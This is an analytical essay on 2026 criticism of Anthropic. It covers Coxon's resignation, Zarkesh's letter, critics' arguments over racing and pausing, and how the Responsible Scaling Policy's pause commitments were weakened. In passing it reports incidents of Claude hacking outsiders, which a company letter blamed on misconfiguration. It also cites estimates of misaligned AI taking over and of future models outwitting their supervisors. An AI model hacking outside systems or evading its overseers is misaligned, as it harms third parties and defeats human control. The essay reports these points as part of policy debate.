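Coxon's words don't fit Amodei's description of them very well. He left Anthropic's pretraining team on 8 September, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them at OpenAI. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors to the most advanced model than on safety.

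"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted. He said staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

Amodei was right that Coxon's complaint wasn't only about Anthropic, and Coxon was arguably harder on OpenAI's staff. But Coxon named Anthropic, had just left the company, and disavowed Amodei's account almost immediately, as So8res notes. Amodei's account was at best partial, and it moved the discussion from a question about extinction to a safer topic.

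Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he also gave up his equity to leave. The listing came about ten weeks later. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. Giving up the equity makes it hard to suspect him of acting for money, but it doesn't show that his criticism is correct.

People attacked him anyway. Marcus thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction, but defended him against lies about how long he had worked at Anthropic, an absurd claim that he was an entry-level employee, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks some of what Coxon says is true and some is speculative, and that journalists too rarely separate what he is in a position to know from what is outside his expertise. That seems fair. Coxon can testify to how people at two frontier companies think, but his experience pretraining models gives him only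 limited authority to forecast that humanity might not be here in five years.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, soon replied that Coxon's description of the company was correct and that it had no plan yet. This is a remarkable thing for someone in his job to say publicly. It also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, since many companies would have fired him for saying it.

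Anthropic's official answer was more conventional. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson says the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about AI's risks. Anthropic also cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its RSP, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. Seven months earlier, however, Anthropic had removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Strong safeguards on today's models also don't really address Coxon's worry about how the race would affect the companies' judgement as they built much more powerful ones.

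Coxon's post reached far more people than the AI safety community usually does. In *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days and grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. Amodei's first essay on pacing appeared four days after the resignation. The timing doesn't show that Coxon prompted the essay, but many people read it with his accusations fresh in their minds.

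### The protest and Adler's remark

On 19 November Coxon returned to Anthropic's headquarters, this time to speak outside to more than 100 protesters demanding a ban on RSI, Nolan reported. The crowd was small for a protest against a company that investors valued at about $1.76 trillion by the end of that day. But the protesters made a specific demand, unlike the Statement's signatories.

Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". This sounds strange beside Coxon's comparison, because it suggests that the company whose staff best understand the danger is also the most likely to cause a disaster. One possible explanation is that the risk depends on how powerful a company's models are as well as on how careful its people are. If a cautious company builds the first AI able to kill everyone, it may for a while be the only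 company that could cause that disaster. A person can therefore agree with these researchers and still think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals.

This also makes the remark less damning than it sounds. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI reached the same point a few months later, OpenAI would become the company most likely to get everyone killed, and it might have taken fewer precautions.

### If Anthropic withdrew

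That is the best reply to all of these critics' arguments. If Karnofsky is right that progress would hardly slow without Anthropic, the frontier would be left to people who, by Coxon's own account, understand the danger less well. They would no longer have to compete with a company that publishes detailed risk reports and lets evaluators in. Anyone who wants Anthropic gone has to explain why that world would be safer, and the Statement does not.

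Some critics call for measures that need not hand Anthropic's rivals the lead. A ban on RSI, for example, could bind those rivals as well. Soares argues about what Anthropic's leaders owe everyone if they keep building, and leaves open whether they should stop.

Other critics think the reply is part of the danger, because every company can use it. Soares attributes the excuse to the leaders of AI companies in general, and they can't all be the most careful. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an article in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes what happens when companies loosen their commitments on the grounds that a company with strict ones would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further, and everybody can end up worse off even if each step is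 sensible for the company that takes it.

Shaya Zarkesh, who once found the reply persuasive, has given the fullest answer to it. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team and resigned in late summer 2026, partly from doubt that Anthropic's existence had made the world better off. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) still believes that the company's founding premise was sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, and gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices.

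Zarkesh traces the problem to the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. People who believe this have an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier for them to compromise on safety to do so. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for the company to risk falling behind.

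Anyone who argues that less careful companies would lead in Anthropic's absence also has to consider how Anthropic has affected those companies. Zarkesh thinks it has accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, and by helping China through distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. Zarkesh also blames Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and China for hampering cooperation. The letter doesn't quantify these effects, so it can't show that Anthropic has done more harm than good. But it does show why that question can't be settled just by asking which company is the most careful today.

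Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic's people have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and Sam Altman. Much of their justification for building at the frontier is that they don't trust anyone else to lead, and thinking more charitably of their rivals would weaken it. Zarkesh says individuals have a motive too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving, during hundreds of conversations with employees at other labs, safety researchers and journalists.

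Those conversations aren't neutral evidence either. People at rival companies had good reason to present themselves well to someone who had just quit Anthropic, and Anthropic's low opinion of them may still be correct even if it is convenient. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so their distrust began with experience. Zarkesh also offers one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on how people came across in conversation. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, closely guarded figures for how well they predict text, without assurance that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", but accepts that OpenAI may expect to benefit if the industry uses the measure to set limits.

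In the letter, Zarkesh describes Anthropic as in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, provided its people question some of the beliefs that got them there. Zarkesh doesn't conclude that the company should close. Any agreement to slow down will require companies to trust one another over ambiguous cases, even with outside evaluators present. Almost any mechanism they come up with will also face reasonable objections, and Zarkesh worries that even Anthropic may struggle to tell its honest objections from its commercial ones.

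## The case that Anthropic is better than its rivals but has drifted

Zarkesh wants Anthropic to think differently rather than shut down. Several other critics similarly credit the company with real sacrifices and don't treat its founding idea as a fraud, but think it has argued or acted badly in ways it could correct. Some of this criticism began long before the stock market listing.

### An early argument about "doomerism"

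In January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 19,000-word warning about the dangers of AI (Amodei, 2026). Before describing those dangers, he set out rules for discussing them, the first of which was to "avoid doomerism". He meant both the belief that disaster is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and any "quasi-religious" thinking about the risks. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought the backlash that followed was inevitable.

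Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed with the essay's core message and was glad Amodei had written it. But he thought the passage on doomerism confused people who make sensationalist claims that the risk is very high with people who reasonably believe it is. Greenblatt himself puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 40%. He complained that Amodei tended to argue against simplified versions of the case for high risk and then conclude that the risk was low. He wanted Amodei to answer the people who have careful reasons for thinking the risk is high, some of whom work on Anthropic's alignment science team.

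Amodei did acknowledge such people, writing that many had been thinking about AI risks in "an analytic and sober way" for years. But he didn't say in that passage what they had concluded, and a newcomer could easily finish it believing that only cranks expect a catastrophe.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which Evan Hubinger adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, supports Greenblatt's point about the staff. Hubinger says that most current models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection, he'd probably pick Claude, though he thinks it would be close. But he is still very worried about future models. He thanks Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, among others, for discussion or comments, so the company's leaders evidently knew the argument. It counts in Anthropic's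 favour that people there can disagree, but this also makes it odder that its chief executive's best-known warning, two months later, said so little about the argument.

Greenblatt's own case for high risk depends largely on speed. Once AI systems do most AI research, he argues, many years of progress might fit into one. The resulting systems could be so much more capable than people that nobody could understand many of their actions, even after substantial investigation. It might also be hard to give them the right long-term goals. Methods that control today's models could then fail. Companies that take this problem seriously mainly hope that AI will automate safety research and improve those methods in time. Greenblatt accepts that this could work but sees several ways it could go wrong. He thought Amodei relied too much on evidence from current models, which may be a poor guide to such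 different successors.

By September, Amodei had moved towards Greenblatt on this point, since the speed of recursive self-improvement (RSI) was one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In January he had favoured limited rules until there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He can fairly say that the evidence arrived and he changed his mind. Greenblatt worried that evidence strong enough to move politicians might come later than a sensible person would need it, so he had wanted Amodei to separate what a reasonable government should do from what was politically possible at the time.

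Greenblatt also thought the essay gave the impression that Anthropic had the situation under control. He estimated that the chance of an AI takeover would be around 20% even if Anthropic led its rivals by three months. Another reader disputed his interpretation because the essay called for legislation, which suggests that having a responsible company in the lead wouldn't be enough, but agreed that Anthropic's own models could very plausibly pose a substantial risk. The exchange was friendly compared with this autumn's disputes, but it already contained the main technical disagreement.

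### Whether careful operation is enough

Mowshowitz reacted more warmly to the January essay. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* he called it good in many respects and "a mild positive update on Anthropic", but also found major problems. By late October, after the leaked draft bill and the company's defence of it, he was calling Anthropic "a frustrating company".

He can consistently judge Anthropic to be both the best available company and inadequate because he is comparing it with two different things. Anthropic does fairly well against the other companies building frontier models. It may still fall well short of what the problem requires, and OpenAI being less careful doesn't lower that requirement. He also has mixed feelings about the quality of Claude, writing that Anthropic's very good models are "not entirely a good thing".

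In December Mowshowitz named the belief he thinks Amodei needs, the "operational excellence theory of alignment". The theory is that competent developers who are moderately cautious can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks nothing else could justify the race to the top, because spreading good practices through the industry helps only if the practices are good enough. He accepts that the theory contains some important truth, since careless developers can certainly make the risks much worse, and safeguards on today's systems do in practice solve most of the problems apart from the economic and social ones.

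Greenblatt, Hubinger and Mowshowitz could therefore all agree with Amodei about much of what Anthropic does now, but they doubt that success with current models will carry over to much more capable ones. Nobody can test this directly because those models don't exist yet.

Anthropic delayed its Mythos models to strengthen their safeguards against cyberattacks. Two people could agree on every fact about Mythos and still disagree about whether Anthropic is a safe company, because they fear different dangers. If the main danger is that people will misuse AI or that developers will be sloppy, the delay is roughly what a safe company should do, and Anthropic mostly has to keep doing it. If the main danger is that a future model will pursue its own goals and outwit the people supervising it, the delay was worthwhile but did nothing about the biggest problem.

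Amodei thinks careful developers can reduce the risk of loss of control as well as misuse. But he is confident that the right choices can make the risks "very small," which goes well beyond what Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, is prepared to say.

### Calvin's nine items

Calvin's criticism is mostly about Anthropic's direction, and someone could accept it without having any opinion on how hard alignment is. As Constantin reported, he wrote on 19 October that the company's answer to the backlash over its draft bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He then listed nine things that made him wonder what Anthropic had become. Amodei's answers, as Mowshowitz summarises them, divide the items into three groups:

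- Amodei called four items ordinary business: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude now "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and massive spending on computing to speed up the company's AI research.
- He defended two as necessary for flexibility: the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which drops the unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally.
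- He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three better: a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed incidents of Claude hacking outsiders on a misconfiguration; the remark that "you can't do safety from second place"; and the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

"Ordinary business" is a reasonable answer to a charge of wrongdoing, since every frontier company needs chips and customers can't use Claude without them. It's a weaker answer to Calvin, who was asking whether Anthropic still differs from other AI companies. Amodei also pointed out that these four items predate his call to pace the frontier. That means he wasn't going against his own advice at the time, but most of the computing power Anthropic has arranged to buy will presumably be running long after September.

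Amodei took responsibility for the last three items. Mowshowitz reads him as also thinking that a company shouldn't aim for zero mistakes, which is sensible, since a company that never made any would probably be too timid to be much use. But honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the company that makes them and sometimes help it, and all three of these served Anthropic's interests, at least until people noticed them. The letter made Claude look less dangerous, the remark about second place gave Anthropic a reason to stay in front, and on Calvin's reading the draft bill would have made it extremely hard for any government to block a company's models.

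Calvin chose his examples to make a point, so a pattern among them is weaker evidence than a pattern in a random sample would be. Amodei could reply with cases where Anthropic has arguably been too cautious, such as its biological safeguards. Amodei said his own nine choices "far outweigh" Calvin's.

The two lists mostly bear on different questions. Amodei's shows that Anthropic was still making sacrifices over the past year, which is strong evidence against the claim that it has stopped caring about safety. But finding drift requires comparing what Anthropic promised or did at one date with what it promised or did later. The RSP allows that comparison better than anything else on Calvin's list because the earlier commitments are in writing. Amodei's admissions about the other items have attracted more attention, but the items he still defends may be better evidence of where the company is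 going.

Legitimate considerations may have forced some of the choices Calvin dislikes, just as Mowshowitz thinks they forced several of the choices that had significant downsides. Outsiders see what a company does but rarely what else it could have done, so they can easily give it too much credit or blame.

### From self-trust to distrust of rivals

The altruistic case for staying ahead that Zarkesh describes could make a company drift even if its people don't become greedy or cynical. Zarkesh dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December. The updated text praises Anthropic for the delay to its next pretraining run that Amodei announced on 30 November, and for moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh presumably added this praise in the update, and deserves credit for doing so.

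Anthropic may well be more responsible than its competitors, but anyone who believes this also has to believe that the world is worse off if it loses its lead. A precaution that delays Anthropic by three months is then worthwhile only if it reduces danger by more than OpenAI's three-month gain would add. The less someone trusts OpenAI, the larger that added danger seems and the fewer precautions look worthwhile.

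Distrust also makes it harder to agree on a slowdown. Without an agreement, the race continues and staying ahead looks even more necessary. People can keep this cycle going for years while sincerely trying to do good. In one respect the cycle is more worrying than ordinary greed, because hiring more altruistic people wouldn't stop it and might even strengthen it.

One of Zarkesh's examples of safety giving way to competition is zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company keeps no records of what a customer sends to its models or gets back. Anthropic decided to stop offering it, then reversed the decision. Records help a company investigate misuse, which is presumably why Zarkesh considers the reversal a loss for safety. The example isn't ideal, since a hospital or a bank might have excellent reasons for not wanting Anthropic to keep its data, and Anthropic could have given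 in to its customers because they were right.

Zarkesh's account suggests a way to test whether Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals has become a habit, by seeing whether it changes when they do. The account doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic depends on many of the other players not wanting to slow down at all. Zarkesh says that Anthropic's competitors have come to share many of its concerns about AI, and that several companies have now publicly supported pacing the frontier. If they mean it, the race is now more like the prisoner's dilemma that Karnofsky rejected, which companies can escape through an agreement that each of them can check.

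They may not mean it. A company gives up very little by publicly supporting a slowdown, and one that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leader to wait. Zarkesh takes OpenAI's publication of its perplexity losses more seriously, but admits that these figures are only a very rough guide to how much harm a model could do, since they don't reflect later training or safety measures. Anthropic could therefore have good technical reasons to object to a limit based on them.

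The letter also challenges the race to the top. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's example may have limited influence on companies with which it lacks trust, communication and shared standards. Amodei might answer that his strategy doesn't need goodwill, because if OpenAI keeps losing recruits to Anthropic over a safety practice, it has a reason to copy the practice whatever it thinks of him. That works for practices a company can adopt alone without a large sacrifice. But the value of a slowdown to each company depends on what the others do, and losing a few recruits won't persuade OpenAI to slow down while it suspects that Anthropic won't.

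### Racing in order to pause

CA23 tries to work out what Anthropic would do with its lead. The post describes a "revealed strategy", drawing on the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want better than their statements do. The plan it infers from outside the company is to race ahead, pause for alignment research and then gamble on a pivotal act. This is not company policy, and Amodei denies that he is rushing to build safe AI first.

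People who fear AI have seriously defended something like this plan, reckless as it sounds when stated so baldly. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of it in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published on 31 October. His preferred plan, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which researchers would work on alignment or other preparations. His Plan C applies if that fails and the race continues. The companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for a period equal to their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and then, just before the others could build a superintelligence, release one that they hope is aligned.

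Alexander wants the pause to come as late as possible because researchers could then study and use AI that is almost superintelligent. Amodei had a similar reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous and says the companies would have to get many subtle points right, but he finds it hard to think of a better plan if nobody can arrange a global pause in time.

CA23 first objects that a lead of less than a month would give Anthropic very little extra time. Researchers might fix a known fault in that time, but they could hardly expect to solve a problem that the field has failed to solve for years, even with excellent AI assistance. Greenblatt's estimates support this objection. He put the risk of takeover at around 20% with a three-month lead and thought a lead of two or three years, used well, would make it substantially lower, but he didn't think such a long lead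 was likely. These are one person's guesses, but anyone who thinks extra time makes AI safer should be worried by a plan that leaves less than a month for the hardest part of the work.

Anthropic would also have to recognise the most capable model it can control, and pause there, before building one it can't. The pressure to be first encourages everyone to think they can safely build one more model. If Anthropic paused too late, it might not get the chance to use its advantage, though pausing too early would waste some of it.

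A single theft could also erase a lead that took a year to build. Greenblatt wrote in January that AI companies protected their models so poorly that the most capable attackers could easily steal them. He added that once AI automates AI research, progress might be so fast that even cutting the computing power devoted to that research by a factor of five or ten wouldn't gain much time. He still thought a large advantage in computing power would allow a moderate slowdown, so these are reasons not to count on a lead, but they don't show that leads are useless.

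Alexander's version of the plan has one big advantage over the strategy CA23 attributes to Anthropic, because it lets careful companies combine their leads. If Anthropic is less than a month ahead of OpenAI and won't cooperate with it, Anthropic has less than a month to make its models safe. If the two companies paused together, they would have until the next company caught up, which could be considerably longer. Zarkesh's complaint about distrust is closely connected to CA23's complaint about time, because by refusing to trust OpenAI, Anthropic may be giving up the time it would need to make its own models safe.

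This depends on whether OpenAI can be trusted, because a joint pause would be worse than no pause if OpenAI secretly kept training. Embedded evaluators could reduce that risk.

### What these critics want from Anthropic

Alexander also describes the opinion that separates these critics from the people who reject Anthropic outright, which he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). Its supporters believe that companies worried about alignment must stop even if the race would continue without them, and that employees who share the worry should quit. Alexander objects that this would sacrifice the chances of Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause. He recalls that until about 2023 most of the AI safety community thought a pause so unlikely that it should mainly prepare for the backup. He agrees that a pause has become more likely since then, but thinks that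 many people have gone too far and forgotten why anyone wanted careful companies at the frontier.

Elmore is clearly on the other side of that line, since she doesn't think any company should be building superintelligence now. Soares is harder to place. Alexander could accept the duty Soares describes, because Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for a global pause while preparing for failure. Zarkesh quit, but he wrote to the people who stayed and thinks they are well placed to do good.

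Some of these critics' requests would be much harder to meet than others. Greenblatt wanted Amodei to engage with the best arguments for high risk and to say plainly that "destroying humanity" could mean the deaths of most people alive. He also wanted him to stop implying that democracies should use AI to overpower authoritarian countries instead of making deals with them. He thought the two sides could verify a slowdown, for instance by each destroying a large fraction of its computing hardware. Amodei has since named China as a partner for agreements, though his proposals are much more modest than that.

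Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to keep answering its critics at length, as Amodei answered Calvin, and to stop asking Congress for weaker rules than the danger calls for. CA23 has suggestions for individual employees as well as for the company, which makes sense if one thinks people inside Anthropic can still change its course.

Zarkesh's request is the most demanding. Anthropic could satisfy much of Greenblatt's by writing different essays, but Zarkesh's would require it to accept an imperfect limit on its own models, even if that limit helped OpenAI more, and to rely on competitors it has distrusted for years.

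## Whether Anthropic weakened its safety commitments

Zarkesh wants Anthropic to accept a limit, and it has accepted one before. In 2023 it promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models, with almost no exception for what other companies were doing. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Critics say it has also weakened its commitments about pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, its commitments under California law and its record-keeping on how businesses use its models. The documents support some of these complaints much better than others.

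### Staying near the frontier

Anthropic's early public statements promised less than many people remember. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, the company wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also wrote that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. These statements describe a cautious practice but don't include a promise never to release the world's best model.

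Some people who spoke to Amodei privately came away expecting more. One writer who talked with him in October 2022 understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only its second-best models to the public, and wait for another company to move first. The writer said others had the same impression, and Carlsmith reports something similar about early investors. Another critic says people at Anthropic later described this as a working priority at the time, never an explicit commitment. These recollections are good evidence of what people believed, though not of what Amodei promised. Still, Anthropic had a reason to correct any investors who mistakenly believed this.

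Anthropic's position is now close to the opposite, since Amodei argues that the race to the top works much better from the front. The Mythos delay looks a little like the old plan, except that Anthropic was waiting for stronger safeguards, not for a rival. Anthropic's attitude seems to have changed gradually, without announcements like those it made about its safety policy. It is fair to say that Anthropic changed its position quietly, but saying that it broke a pledge would go too far.

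### How the original pause worked

The first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a real pledge. Anthropic (2023) based it on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level matched a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions required. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, access to it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe.

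The pause worked like this:

1. Anthropic tested each model for the next level's abilities every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold.
2. It designed the tests to give a warning before the model became as dangerous as the next level implied.
3. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's security was ready, training could continue.
4. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training couldn't resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security in place.
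5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

Releasing an ASL-3 model also required that world-class experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it. These requirements could therefore stop Anthropic from training a model if security was weak, or from releasing one if protection against misuse was weak.

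Anthropic could loosen these rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards wouldn't have counted as such an emergency.

### Weaker before version 3

The pledge had already become less strict by 2026. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticized the company for promising only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due.

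Version 2's change to the emergency exception mattered more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, says the change allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The pause then depended on how rivals behaved, but Anthropic continued to present the policy as if it didn't. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and put the exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that many people took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

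The charge that Anthropic weakened its commitments quietly fits the changes of 2025 best. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define its ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. Its public change log listed a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but did not mention the promise this replaced. In May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the omission. Obsolete later added a clarification that a marked-up copy linked from the log did discuss the change, so a careful reader could have found it there, though not from the log's summary alone.

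That same May, Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use for the first time. It also narrowed the security standard they had to meet, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change in the log as a minor revision. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that most of the danger came from large numbers of people getting around its safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic should have expected some suspicion for relaxing the standard in the month it first had to meet it.

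### What version 3 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are missing | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry-wide recommendations |
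| Dangerous models from other companies | They do not make it "acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk | "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" |
| Preparing for a pause | Anthropic will "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" | No equivalent |
| More capable future models | Anthropic will define each new safety level before it needs it | Developers should make "a strong argument" that their models are safe |
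| Public reporting | Test results after release, "where possible" | A risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only Anthropic uses |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and Williams and Freund stress that it didn't lower any existing safeguard. The weakened commitments concern future models more dangerous than today's, but those were the models people most wanted a pause for.

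Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that its own is safe. Anthropic would then have to match their level of protection before going ahead. These promises are sensible, but neither would help much in a close race between companies with different standards. The first wouldn't apply if a competitor were a few weeks behind, and the second wouldn't apply if even one of those competitors couldn't make a strong case for safety.

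Anthropic could still pause. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. This indicates its intentions, but nobody could show that it had broken such a promise.

### Testing Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Williams and Freund largely accept this. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it explicitly refused to use their dangerous models as an excuse for its own. It also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

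Anthropic's view of governments had changed. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the world would recognise the dangers by the time its models reached the higher levels, so that governments could help with safeguards no company could manage alone. Instead, it said, politicians had come to favour competitiveness and growth. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty with a report in which the research organisation RAND described SL5, its highest security standard, as "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also changed SL4, the next standard down, from a future commitment to a recommendation.

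Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause. The incentive was real, but Anthropic's record counts somewhat against this argument, because when it was unsure whether its models had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it put the safeguards in place as a precaution. The old rule therefore worked in a doubtful case, at least when Anthropic could afford to follow it.

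Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. Their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative, but they became more positive after studying it. They were less worried than some critics about losing the pause, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to use it.

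Anthropic could instead have promised a pause of, say, two months whenever its safeguards fell short, followed by a public decision about whether to continue. A short pause would have reduced its lead without taking it out of the race, and would have served as a warning in a way that a document can't. Williams and Freund similarly say the full pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a risk report in which Anthropic admits the risk is unacceptable but defends releasing the model anyway.

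Amodei's appeal to flexibility, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, is less convincing because the board could already change the old policy, though Anthropic had to publish any change before acting on it. Under version 3, Anthropic can go ahead without the recommended safeguards and explain why in its next risk report. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. This approval requirement is a real check, but it is much easier to satisfy than a rule that training must stop.

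Anthropic's strongest defence is that it now tells the public more. In its risk reports, it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers, and the reports can cover models it hasn't released. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Another useful addition is its promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

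The outside review requirement is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic's executives, its board or the Trust decide whether the missing information is that important.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, which could be less than 4% of a company of more than 5,000, and to give everyone else with that clearance a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic has good security reasons for this, especially as it grows. But the change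 reduces the number of employees who can check the full reports for misleading cuts, a safeguard Anthropic had itself cited.

Anthropic published version 3 and its reasons for the changes on the day the policy took effect, and it keeps the old versions online. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz faulted the company for breaking promises that people had relied on but credited it with saying so openly in advance. However, the announcement doesn't contain the word "pause". Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote in a separate post of his own that its biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause. The MisAnthropic Statement is therefore wrong if "quietly" means secretly, but it has some basis if the word means that Anthropic said least about the change its critics were most likely to object to.

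### The framework for California

Anthropic wrote a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan, on 19 December 2025. Anthropic said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law's requirements or differ from them.

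Calvin had called the framework weaker than the RSP and said it had no binding rules on internal use. Internal use matters because a company could use a dangerous model for its own research long before releasing it. The framework covers sabotage and loss of control, two of the main dangers of internal use. It also covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, which version 3 of the RSP leaves out, so it isn't weaker in every respect.

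But Anthropic can describe how it assesses a danger without promising to stop using a model that fails the assessment. SB 53 mainly requires the description. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the law, give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of those risks. A framework could meet all these requirements and still match what Calvin described. Amodei defended this document, too, as necessary for flexibility, which suggests that Calvin had not simply misread it.

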